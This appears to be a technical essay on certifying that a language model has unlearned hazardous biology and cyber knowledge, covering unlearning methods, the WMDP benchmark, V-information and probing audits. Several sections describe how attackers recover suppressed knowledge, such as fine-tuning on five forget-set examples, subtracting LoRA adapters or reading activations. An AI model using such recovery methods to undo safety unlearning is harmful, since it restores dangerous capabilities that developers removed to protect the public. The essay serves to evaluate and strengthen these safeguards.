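# Choosing the attacker family when certifying that a language model has unlearned hazardous knowledge

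## Unlearned models and who tries to recover what they lost

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. Researchers first studied it for privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. More recently, researchers have also applied unlearning to safety. Language models learn from enormous scrapes of the internet, which include text about pathogens and breaking into computer systems, and developers would like to offer a model that cannot help with either. An *unlearned model* here is a trained model that somebody has altered so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge.

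That definition depends on what the model shows, but a model can stop showing knowledge for several reasons, and not all of them would impede a determined attacker. A developer who wants a regulator to rely on the removal therefore needs something like a *removal certificate*, a written claim that no attacker in a named family, with a named budget, recovers more than a stated amount of the knowledge. The *attacker family* is the set of extraction methods the claim covers.

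### Weights, activations and adapters

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers, arranged in matrices and stacked in layers. The model turns text into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer multiplies those vectors by its matrices and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts them into scores, called logits, for every possible next token. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, using weights that stay fixed from one conversation to the next.

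A language model's knowledge of influenza is whatever in its weights makes the right continuation likely, not a sentence that someone could find there. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, that real removal has to change the weights. Some attackers only type prompts. Others work inside the model, either by reading its activations or by *tampering*, which means changing the weights or activations.

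The usual way to change weights is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a chatbot and to make a model unlearn, and attackers use it to undo the unlearning. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware, but this does little to stop attackers of modest means, because they can use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The method freezes each original matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, while a pair of adapters of rank 8 (each eight numbers wide) has 65,536. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable values by up to 10,000 times and the memory for training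 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, with results about as good as full fine-tuning.

Developers can also use LoRA for unlearning, but anyone who holds the adapter can subtract *BA* and recover the original matrix. Ren and colleagues argue that unlearning through LoRA cannot truly erase anything because the base model stays frozen. That claim is slightly too strong, since a developer can merge the adapter into the weights and keep *B* and *A* private, so that nobody else can simply subtract *BA*. But the merged matrix still gives exactly the old output for any input that *A* maps to zero, and when the rank is low, these inputs span nearly all dimensions of the input space.

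### How developers make a model unlearn

Most methods need two collections of text, a *forget set* that represents what the model should lose and a *retain set* that represents what it should keep. In the privacy setting, the ideal result is easy to define. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, aim for the model one would get by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone. The ideal is harder to define for hazardous knowledge, because no one has a complete list of the documents that taught it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used biology papers as a sample of the domain to be forgotten and ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set. They also tried a retain set of harmless biology, which worked less well, apparently because it retaught some of the unlearned material. With the Wikipedia retain set, however, the model also lost much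 of its introductory virology.

*Gradient difference* is the most direct method. Training normally lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. Gradient difference lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set, and is named for subtracting one loss from the other. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, credits the method to work from 2022. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, still counts methods of this type among the most widely used.

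Loss has no upper limit, so a method that raises it has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the loss on its own soon makes a model produce gibberish, and they proposed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to prevent this. NPO adapts a form of training that shows the model a better and a worse answer, but uses only the worse one. It weights the update from each example by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the model's current probability of giving the unwanted answer divided by its original probability, and β is a constant. The weight starts at 1 and falls close to 0 once the answer has become very unlikely.

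*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, targets a model's activations rather than its outputs. It picks one random direction and trains three neighbouring layers until hazardous text, whatever its content, produces activations near a large multiple of that direction, which leaves later layers with little information about the text. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain text near their original values.

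*Circuit breaking* is similar to RMU. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train LoRA adapters to make the activations on harmful text orthogonal to those of the original model, again using a retain set to protect the rest. Across a range of attacks on a Llama-3 chat model with 8 billion weights, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. This is good evidence about what the model will write under attack, but because the tests didn't measure lost knowledge, it is weak evidence about what the weights still hold.

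### Refusal, suppression and absence

A model may give no useful answer to a question about enhancing a virus because its developer trained it to refuse. In that case the knowledge is intact, and an attacker needs only a jailbreak, a way of getting past the refusal. The developer may instead have suppressed the knowledge, so that the model answers wrongly or incoherently even when it complies, but enough remains in the weights for someone to recover it. Or the model may never have learned the information.

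Ordinary test scores separate these cases poorly. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To stop refusals from hiding an answer, they ignored what the model wrote and took whichever of the four letters it gave the highest probability. The original model scored 64.4%. RMU lowered the score to 29.9% and NPO to 29.5%, but refusal training alone on the same topics lowered it further, to 27.9%. Ranking the three by this score would therefore suggest that the refusal-trained model had forgotten the most.

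The line between suppressing and removing knowledge is also unclear for unlearning methods. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention. They place gradient difference and NPO among the methods meant to remove knowledge and RMU among those meant to suppress it, but add that no theory guarantees removal even for the first group. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledged that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it, because it alters only three layers.

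The case that a model lacks hazardous knowledge is stronger when it rests on the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text on dual-use biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the main training collection. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, and the whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Filters can miss relevant text, however, and the filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, which shows that a model can use a fact it never learned.

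Filtered models can also serve as a *never-trained baseline*. When an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on biology papers and its score rises, the rise could be *recovery* of knowledge still in the weights or *re-teaching* from the attacker's papers. Fine-tuning a model that was never trained on the subject on the same papers helps to tell the two apart. If both models' scores rise at the same rate, the attack provides no evidence about what the unlearned model retained. Filtering costs little for a developer who plans it before training, but a matched baseline for an existing model is expensive because it requires training another model.

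### Who can reach what

Most people use a model through a chat window or an API, the interface through which other software calls it. They send text and get text back, sometimes with logits, and the provider can log or filter what they do, or close their accounts. RMU was built for this setting, where anyone with an email address and perhaps a credit card is a plausible attacker.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. Customers upload examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts the result without releasing the weights. Most customers are businesses adapting a model to their own work, but a malicious customer can upload examples too. Li and colleagues left fine-tuning after unlearning outside their threat model because a provider can always apply unlearning last, just before serving the model. The argument is sound, but it requires the provider to repeat the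 unlearning and testing for each customised model, and a certificate for the base model would not carry over. They also suggest that approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, could keep access to the original model under strict identity and purpose checks. Those users would have a model that still contains the hazardous knowledge, so a certificate for such a service would have to specify which version it covers.

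Other attackers have the weights themselves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while those of a closed model are available only to staff with the right permissions or to a thief. People with the weights can read every activation, train adapters, delete neurons and try again as often as they like with no one watching. O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of biology text in about 17 hours, using only two data-centre GPUs. A developer who later learns of a better attack cannot recall the copies. In 2025 the same researchers estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability, so regulators cannot treat this attacker as a rare exception.

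Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that there are many ways to extract knowledge from a model and that relying on a few measures leaves other failures unexamined. An attacker's level of access narrows the list of methods they could use but does not fully determine it. Two people with the same downloaded model file may differ greatly in skill, data and patience, so a certificate needs to state an *attack budget* (the examples, training steps, compute, money, search and skill it assumes) as well as a level of access.

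### The WMDP benchmark and its shortcut

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 four-choice questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Li and colleagues, with a consortium of academics and consultants, spent more than $200,000 on it. Because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, they wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge instead. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public set, both before and after unlearning with RMU, which is decent support for the proxy. However, WMDP tests factual knowledge, and a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to use it.

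O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options without knowing any biology. Unlearning papers tend to treat 25% as the floor and take a score near it to mean the model has forgotten, which is wrong, or at least badly misleading, for the biology part.

In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU reduced Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. The original model had almost 39 points of apparent knowledge to lose if measured from the 25% expected from random guessing, but fewer than 18 if measured from the 46% that a test-wise person with no biology could reach. The unlearned model scored about 15 points below that 46%, which suggests that it can no longer process such questions normally or use the shortcuts, rather than that it only lacks the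 knowledge. Similarly, an attack that raises a score from 30% to 46% may have restored only the habit of picking long answers.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also built a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together, and the evaluator compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. When they attacked the activations of their filtered models, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores on the second version did not. They suspect that the attack had taught the models tricks for multiple choice. Anyone who reports a WMDP score in a certificate should state which version produced it.

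Even with better questions, the result of an unlearning test depends on the attacker. Łucki and colleagues tested the RMU version of Zephyr published by the method's developers. They first tried to read answers directly from its activations, layer by layer, and even the best layer gave only 31.8% on the biology questions. Then they fine-tuned the same model on five examples from the forget set, far too few to teach the subject, and it reached 62.4%, within about two points of the original. The model would have passed the first test and failed the second, though neither involved a measurement error. How much information a model holds about an answer depends on who is trying to extract it, and a quantity called V-information defines this dependence precisely. A claim that knowledge has been removed should therefore name the attackers it covers, because whether it is true depends on them.

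## Writing an attacker as a set of allowed predictors

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces V-information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another to somebody who can use only a stated set of prediction methods. Mutual information, the standard measure, ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. The paper starts with the example of intercepted messages. An opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer learns almost nothing from them. Cryptographers therefore consider adversaries with limited resources, and the paper does something similar for information in general.

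A model with a suppressed fact is like an encrypted message, since the fact is still there for anyone with the means to extract it. Some researchers define removal as zero mutual information, which would require a developer to defeat an attacker with unlimited computing power. With V-information, the developer can make a weaker claim about a particular set of attackers.

### Predictive families and V-information

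Let Y be what the attacker wants to know, such as the right answer to a four-choice question, and let X be whatever the attacker gets from the model. A predictor *f* takes a value of X and returns a probability for every possible answer. It must also return probabilities when it gets no input, which Xu and colleagues write as ∅.

A *predictive family* V is a set of such predictors that meets one condition, *optional ignorance*. If any predictor in V returns a distribution P for some input, then V must also contain a predictor that returns P for every X and for ∅. This means an attacker may always ignore the model. A linear probe meets the condition because the attacker can set the weights on the input to zero.

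The cost of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the right answer. A probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, one half costs 1 bit, and certainty costs nothing. The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over *f* in V of the average of −log₂ *f*(y | x)

The V-entropy H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see only ∅. V-information is the difference:

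I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is never negative and is zero when X and Y are independent. It equals mutual information when V contains every possible predictor.

Computation can increase V-information but not mutual information, and this difference matters a lot for unlearning. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it greatly increases the V-information for a reader who can't break the code. Fine-tuning can likewise make the knowledge in an unlearned model usable again. A developer can also lower V-information for a weak family without removing any knowledge, so a low value shows how little that family can extract, but not whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

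V-information is also an average, so it can hide individual facts. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) therefore defines a pointwise version, the log loss on one answer without X minus the log loss with X. If a model completely reveals 25 answers to a set of 1,000 four-choice questions and nothing about the rest, the average is only 0.05 bits, yet those 25 could be the ones that matter for hazardous knowledge.

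### Why a stronger attacker can have a lower score

V-information can grow or shrink as the family V grows. It is the entropy without the model minus the conditional entropy with it. Adding predictors to V can't raise either one, because the best available predictor can't get worse. V-information shrinks when the entropy without the model falls more than the conditional entropy.

For example, suppose that C is the right answer to half the questions in a test, that the other three letters share the rest equally, and that the model reveals every answer. A small family contains only predictors that return either 25% on each letter or 97% on one letter and 1% on each of the others. Its lowest average loss is 2 bits per question without the model and 0.04 bits with it, so its V-information is 1.96 bits. A larger family also includes every predictor that returns a fixed distribution. One of these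 matches the uneven answer key, which reduces the loss without the model to 1.79 bits. The loss with the model is still 0.04 bits, so the larger family has a V-information of only 1.75 bits, even though it is the stronger attacker.

If a developer has shown that a family U can extract at most 0.1 bits, a smaller family V contained in U may still extract more. V-information is the difference between a family's entropy without the model and its entropy with the model, and the monotonicity result of Xu and colleagues applies to each entropy separately. It shows that H_V(Y | X) is at least H_U(Y | X), but it doesn't order the differences. A limit on V-information carries over from U to V if both families have the same entropy without the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the task is at least as easy for the larger family if both families can model the overall distribution of answers.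 A certificate can avoid the problem by stating how many bits of uncertainty the attacker still has after using the model.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

An attacker who asks a model about a virus also has the question, and its wording may help. In Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, the remedy is to condition on a baseline B:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

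If B is the text of the question and its options, this is the number of bits the model adds to what a predictor in V could already work out from the text.

The second predictor must take both B and X as input. Many earlier studies trained one probe on B and another on X and subtracted the results, which can give X a negative score if it lacks something that B contains. Hewitt and colleagues compared the two approaches on ELMo, an older language model, using probes that label words with their parts of speech. With separate probes, the model's first contextual layer scored 0.20 bits and its second scored 0.16. When both probes included the baseline, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20. The gap shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02 because some of the information apparently lost in the later layer was already available from the words themselves.

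The conditional version makes V harder to choose. Larger families usually predict answers better from the question text alone, so they rarely share a baseline with smaller ones. Each test question has one right answer, so the family of all possible predictors includes one that gives every right answer without using the model. Both entropies are then zero, and so is the conditional V-information, even for the original model before any unlearning, because the attacker has nothing left to learn from it. The attacker has to be good at extracting knowledge from the model without already knowing the subject. The definition doesn't ensure this, so whoever writes the certificate has to limit the attacker's outside data.

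### Turning accuracy into bits

Most unlearning papers report accuracy instead of bits. For four equally likely options, converting one to the other takes one assumption, that the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. A predictor with accuracy *a* can then put probability *a* on its chosen answer and (1 − *a*)/3 on each of the others. The information it has gained is

2 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/3)

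This comes to 0 bits at 25%, about 0.21 at 50%, about 0.79 at 75%, and the full 2 at 100%. Going from 50% to 75% therefore adds almost three times as many bits as going from 25% to 50%.

In Łucki and colleagues' tests of the RMU version of Zephyr, the layer reading (31.8%) yields 0.02 bits and the five-example fine-tuning (62.4%) yields 0.45, against 0.50 for the original model. Always picking the longest option (46%) yields 0.15 bits without any model. Subtracting that 0.15 leaves about 0.30 bits for the fine-tuned model and −0.13 for the layer reading, which is negative because the layer reading didn't use the longest-option shortcut. A predictor with both the text and the activations could have ignored the activations and scored zero, which is why Hewitt and colleagues give the baseline to both probes.

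By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to information, this formula gives the minimum mutual information for a predictor with accuracy *a* when all answers are equally likely. The actual amount can be much higher. An attacker who can always narrow four options to two, and then guesses, scores 50% but has gained 1 bit, compared with 0.21 by the formula. One who knows half the answers for certain, and knows which half, scores 62.5% after guessing the rest and has also gained 1 bit, compared with 0.45 by the formula. An attacker with access to logits can use them to judge which answers to trust, so accuracy may understate the information available to that attacker. Even a model that is always wrong leaks 0.42 bits, because the attacker can rule out whatever it picks.

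Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also use Fano's inequality to argue that if a probe on an unlearned model's activations can distinguish forgotten texts from others, the activations must hold information about them. Their conclusion is right, but the version of the inequality they print cannot support it, because for a yes-or-no label its lower bound on the error rate is never above zero and so holds however little information the activations contain. The sharper version used for the conversion above does support the conclusion.

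### The four candidate families

Each kind of attacker can now be described by what its predictors receive and what they may do with it.

| Family | What the predictor receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Small probes | The unlearned model's activations for the question | Apply a linear map or a small network, fitted to other questions with known answers |
| Prompting | The model's text, sometimes with logits, for prompts of the attacker's choice | Reword the question, add examples and combine replies, up to a set number of queries |
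| Short fine-tuning | The weights, plus a small set of texts or answered questions | Train for a set number of steps, then question the result |
| Bounded compute | The weights, plus any data the attacker can gather | Anything that costs less than a set amount of computation |

Probes fit the definitions well because activations differ from question to question, as X should. Weights are the same for every question, so for a fine-tuner it makes more sense to put the question and the attacker's own data into the baseline B and measure how much better the attacker does with the unlearned weights than without them. In practice, one can estimate the "without" term by running the same attack on a never-trained model. This isn't quite ∅, since that model still has fluency and general reasoning, but it is better than ∅ for this purpose because the difference then reflects the knowledge that the unlearned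 model kept and not its ability to read English.

Prompting and fine-tuning may also violate optional ignorance. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that most neural models easily meet this condition if fine-tuning freezes no parameters. But LoRA freezes the original matrices, and prompting freezes all the parameters. An attacker who must submit the model's answer may do worse than guessing, so the V-information could be negative. Letting the attacker discard the model's answer, as any real attacker would, fixes this.

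Levels of access nest because someone with the weights and the hardware to run them can compute every activation and answer every query. Any attack that works through an API therefore also works on a downloaded copy. But attacker families with limited budgets may not nest. Neither family contains the other when a prober has 10,000 answered questions and a fine-tuner has five examples, or when a prompter has a million queries and a fine-tuner has a hundred training steps. A certificate for short fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically cover prompting, even though fine-tuning requires deeper access.

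A certificate could cover both families by taking their union. The remaining uncertainty for the union is the lower of the two families' values, so an auditor can test each family separately. But the union doesn't include an attacker who fine-tunes the model and then searches for a good prompt. That attacker belongs to a larger family, which needs its own test. The compute-bounded family includes such combinations as long as the total compute, including the search, stays within the budget.

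### Attackers who have to learn from examples

The infimum in the definition of V-entropy picks the best predictor in the family, as if the attacker already knew which one it was. Hewitt and colleagues state explicitly that they are not concerned with sample efficiency. That is reasonable for studying how a network represents language, but the definition is a poor model of an attacker who has to find a good predictor from five examples.

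Defining an attacker only by its set of allowed predictors is almost useless for fine-tuning. At two bits per question, the answer key to WMDP's biology part takes at most 2,546 bits, and a single pair of LoRA adapters can hold tens of thousands of numbers. If V contains every model that adding adapters could produce, it probably contains one whose adapters store the whole answer key, whether or not the original weights held any biology. The remaining uncertainty would then be close to zero both for the unlearned model and for a model that never saw the subject. Describing a fine-tuning attacker requires restricting its training examples and learning method, as well as the set of models it can produce.

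*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) comes closest to doing this. Its *Bayesian mutual information* replaces the best predictor with the beliefs of an agent who started from a prior and has seen N examples. As N grows, under some technical conditions, this measure converges to the V-information of the family that the prior allows. With little data it can be negative. In one example, two variables are independent and evenly distributed over four values, but the agent wrongly expects them to match more often than chance. The agent's average loss in predicting the first variable is 2 bits without the second and about 2.07 bits with it. In experiments on real data, an agent with very few examples predicted labels worse using activations from BERT, an early language model, than a simple tally of the labels did. An attacker with five examples may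 learn nothing from a model that would reveal a great deal to an attacker with 500.

For a certificate, it may be more natural to ask how many examples an attacker needs. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines the *ε sample complexity* as the smallest number of examples at which a given learning method reaches an average loss of ε. A related measure, *surplus description length*, adds up the loss above ε over the whole course of learning. Whitney and colleagues tried both measures on handwritten digits, representing the images in three ways: as raw pixels, as features from a network trained on other pictures, and as codes from a compression network (an autoencoder). The codes gave the lowest loss of the three with 60 examples but the highest with 31,936. The features reached the target loss of 0.1 after 3,395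 examples, raw pixels needed all 31,936, and the codes never reached it. So a ranking of unlearned models based on a very small attack could reverse under a larger one.

These measures also give a sensible result when an auditor runs out of data. With 60 examples, Whitney and colleagues could report only that each representation needed more than 60. This lower bound applies only to the learning method they used, and a better method might need fewer examples.

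Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of learning as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block uncompressed, using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the inputs make the labels easy to learn, the probe improves early and the message is short. Alice can instead send the probe's weights explicitly, using a number of bits that depends on how precisely Bob needs them. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agree.

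"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" compares real part-of-speech tags with a control task in which every word type gets a random tag. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because a large probe can memorise the tag for each word. The message needed to transmit the tags was longer for the random ones, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. An auditor who reports only a probe's accuracy could therefore credit the model with something the probe learned by itself.

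This leaves open whether an attack recovered knowledge or re-taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a measure called *excess description length*. It is the code length needed to send the labels during the model's first pass through *n* training examples, minus *n* times the final model's loss on fresh examples. The difference estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbed from the training data. The measure resembles surplus description length, but uses the final model's loss instead of the best possible loss, which is usually unknown. For random labels it is about zero, however long the training lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps it on new examples.

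Suppose an attacker fine-tunes on five answered four-choice questions, and accuracy on 1,000 held-out facts rises from 25% to 50%. The five answers carry at most 10 bits, while the rise corresponds to about 210. Most of those bits can't have come from the answers the attacker supplied, which suggests the model already had the knowledge. But Donoway and colleagues show that this isn't conclusive, because a few examples can identify which of many rules applies, and 10 bits are enough to choose between 1,024 rules. If one of those rules is "pick the longest option", the attacker may have gained the 210 bits without recovering any biology. A never-trained baseline would reveal this, since it would learn the same rule.

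Fine-tuning can also improve a score quickly by teaching the model the format of an answer, which is a particular worry with models that produce gibberish after unlearning. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They support their claims in this paper with proofs and toy models, and leave experiments to a companion paper. They also point out that excess description length depends on the training algorithm, so two auditors who fine-tune the same model differently can get different values.

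### What a failed attack proves

An auditor never has the full distribution of questions, only a sample, and the best predictor on a sample may not be the best overall. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error. Suppose every predictor in V gives log-probabilities between −*B* and *B*, and the auditor draws a sample D of |D| independent questions. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by no more than

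4R + 2*B* √(2 ln(1/δ) / |D|)

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, a measure of how well its predictors can fit pure noise. It is small for simple families and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. For linear predictors of a numerical quantity, Xu and colleagues give a version that depends on limits on the size of the inputs and weights and not directly on the number of dimensions, which matters because activations have thousands of dimensions.

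The bound is valid but loose. If every predictor gives each answer at least a 1/16 probability (*B* = 4 bits), the second term alone is 0.61 bits at 95% confidence for a test of 1,273 questions. Reducing it to 0.1 bits would take about 47,000 questions. Since 75% accuracy corresponds to only 0.79 bits, the guarantee is of little use for a test of WMDP's size, and an auditor would need a tighter analysis or many more questions.

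A more basic limit is that the bound compares the true best predictor with the best predictor on the sample, and assumes that the auditor has found the latter. This is reasonable for linear probes because their training loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum, so standard methods reach the lowest loss. The auditor can then say that, up to sampling error, no linear probe does better.

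Nobody has a comparable method for prompts or fine-tuning. The space of prompts is enormous and irregular, and the result of fine-tuning depends on the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and which layers the attacker trains. The best attack in the family is at least as good as any the auditor finds, so a successful attack proves that the family can extract at least as many bits as that attack did. A failed attack sets no upper limit, because another search might extract more.

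Even with ordinary training, an auditor who trains for too long can underestimate how much information is available. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate V-information by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the inputs and another on empty strings, then comparing their losses on held-out data. On a dataset of sentence pairs, their estimates were lowest after ten passes through the training data. Accuracy had barely fallen by then, but the models had become less sure of the right answers.

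Goel and colleagues acknowledge the same asymmetry in their audit. They fit two logistic regression probes, one to the original model's activations and one to the unlearned model's, require their predictions to agree, and estimate how much information about membership of the forget set both models share. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, raising the loss on the forget set left 0.41 bits and RMU left 0.08, while a model retrained without the data had 0.002. These figures are lower bounds on the shared information, so a high one is enough to fail a model. They say they cannot offer certified guarantees, and the low figure for RMU shouldn't be treated as one. Their audit also measures only information about whether a text was in the forget set, and a model could lose that information while keeping the facts in the text.

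### The unlearning game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game, and *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) does the same for unlearning. A dataset is split at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then makes it unlearn the forget set. The adversary gets the unlearned model and a supply of records, all from either the forget set or the test set, and has to guess which set they came from.

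The adversary's *advantage* is the difference between how often it guesses "test set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible splits. An adversary who learns nothing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. The quality of the unlearning method is 1 minus the highest advantage that any efficient adversary can reach. The highest advantage over a set of adversaries plays the same role as the lowest loss over V in V-information, and in both definitions someone has to choose the set.

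The game has a better zero point. Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has an advantage of exactly 0 against a model retrained without the forget set. A bias towards certain records does not change this, because across all splits each record is as likely to land in the forget set as in the test set, and the bias cancels out. Averaging over every split is impractical, so they propose using one split and its mirror image, with the forget and test sets swapped. Two random splits would not be enough, since an adversary with a memorised list of records could get an advantage of 1 without using the model.

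However, the game is the wrong test for hazardous knowledge. It tests whether a model shows traces of particular records, but the same fact can be learned from many records. A model retrained without one set of virology papers gets a perfect score even if it learned the same virology from textbooks in the retain set. In that case, V-information about the answers would still be high. The game suits a person who wants their data deleted much better than a regulator who is worried about what a model can tell people.

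It also has the same problem with failed attacks. Nobody can search all efficient adversaries, so Tu and colleagues test small image classifiers with published attacks that judge one record at a time, and treat the best of these attacks as the maximum. A better attack could therefore lower the quality they report.

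## Testing with small probes on activations

Small probes are the only one of the four attacker families in which an auditor can come close to finding the best attack, at least if the probes are linear. They also take little compute, because the auditor runs the unlearned model once on each question, saves the activations and fits a small predictor to them without changing the model. How strong a certificate the probes can support depends on whether knowledge that remains in the weights also shows up in the activations.

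### Running the test

The auditor first decides what the probe should predict. For WMDP this is usually the letter of the right answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) fits a four-way linear classifier on half the questions and tests it on the other half. In *LUMOS* (2026), the model reads each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the probe predicts whether the answer is right.

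The auditor then chooses which activations to probe. A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 activation vectors for a question of 100 tokens, and the answer may be readable from only a few of them. Auditors commonly train a separate probe for each layer at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole question. Reporting the best layer's test score would inflate the result, since the highest of 32 noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. *LUMOS* avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate development set.

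An evaluator must fit the probe to some removed facts and test it on others. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions can generally fit any labels, even random ones, on a training set of 636 questions, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the model retains the facts. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) look for traces of memorised passages, such as the text of a software licence. A probe trained to separate one memorised passage from one paraphrase was always 100% accurate, because it only had to recognise the words. They therefore train the probe on several passages and test it on one left out of training.

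*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a different split. It works with artificial sequences built from known rules, fits the probe only on rules the model was meant to keep, and tests it on deleted ones. With this design, an auditor could fit a probe on harmless biology and would need dangerous answers only for the test. But the probe succeeds only if the model represents deleted and kept material the same way, so a low score may just mean that the representation has changed.

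Finally, the auditor repeats the procedure on the original model and on a never-trained baseline. If the probe recovers little even from the original model, the test is too weak to be informative. The baseline shows how much a probe can get from the wording of the questions and from general ability. The auditor could subtract this by adapting the conditional method of Hewitt and colleagues. One probe receives the never-trained model's activations and a string of zeros, and another receives the never-trained model's activations and the unlearned model's. The difference between their scores measures what the unlearned model's activations add. With 637 test questions, an accuracy near 25% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points (the general guarantee for V-information is far looser), so small differences mean little.

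In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, Rupa and Andy's probes could tell apart two sets of paraphrases about 80% of the time, although the model had memorised neither. Rupa and Andy subtract this baseline from the accuracy on memorised passages and call the remainder the memorisation gap. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the average gap was 0.323, but an untrained copy with random weights had a gap of 0.188. More than half of the apparent signal therefore came from the architecture and the texts.

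A probe that scores below chance can still be useful to an attacker, who could reverse its predictions. When Rupa and Andy trained models to defeat the probe, a newly fitted probe got almost every label wrong, so they recommend reporting whichever is larger, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy. This correction also raises the scores that random labels produce. Their main statistic on Pythia-70M was the best corrected score over five depths, and one in twenty random labellings scored above 92.9% on it.

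### The logit lens

A language model produces its logits by multiplying its last activations by an output matrix *W*. The *logit lens* takes the activations of an earlier layer, applies the model's usual final rescaling, and multiplies them by the same matrix to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. For a four-choice question, the auditor compares the logits of the four answer letters. Łucki and colleagues took their layer-by-layer readings this way.

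The logit lens is a probe with no training, so it can't learn the task. The auditor therefore needs no training facts and doesn't have to worry about the probe's size. In V-information terms, the family contains a single predictor per layer, plus the option of ignoring the model. But the logit lens finds information only in the form that *W* decodes.

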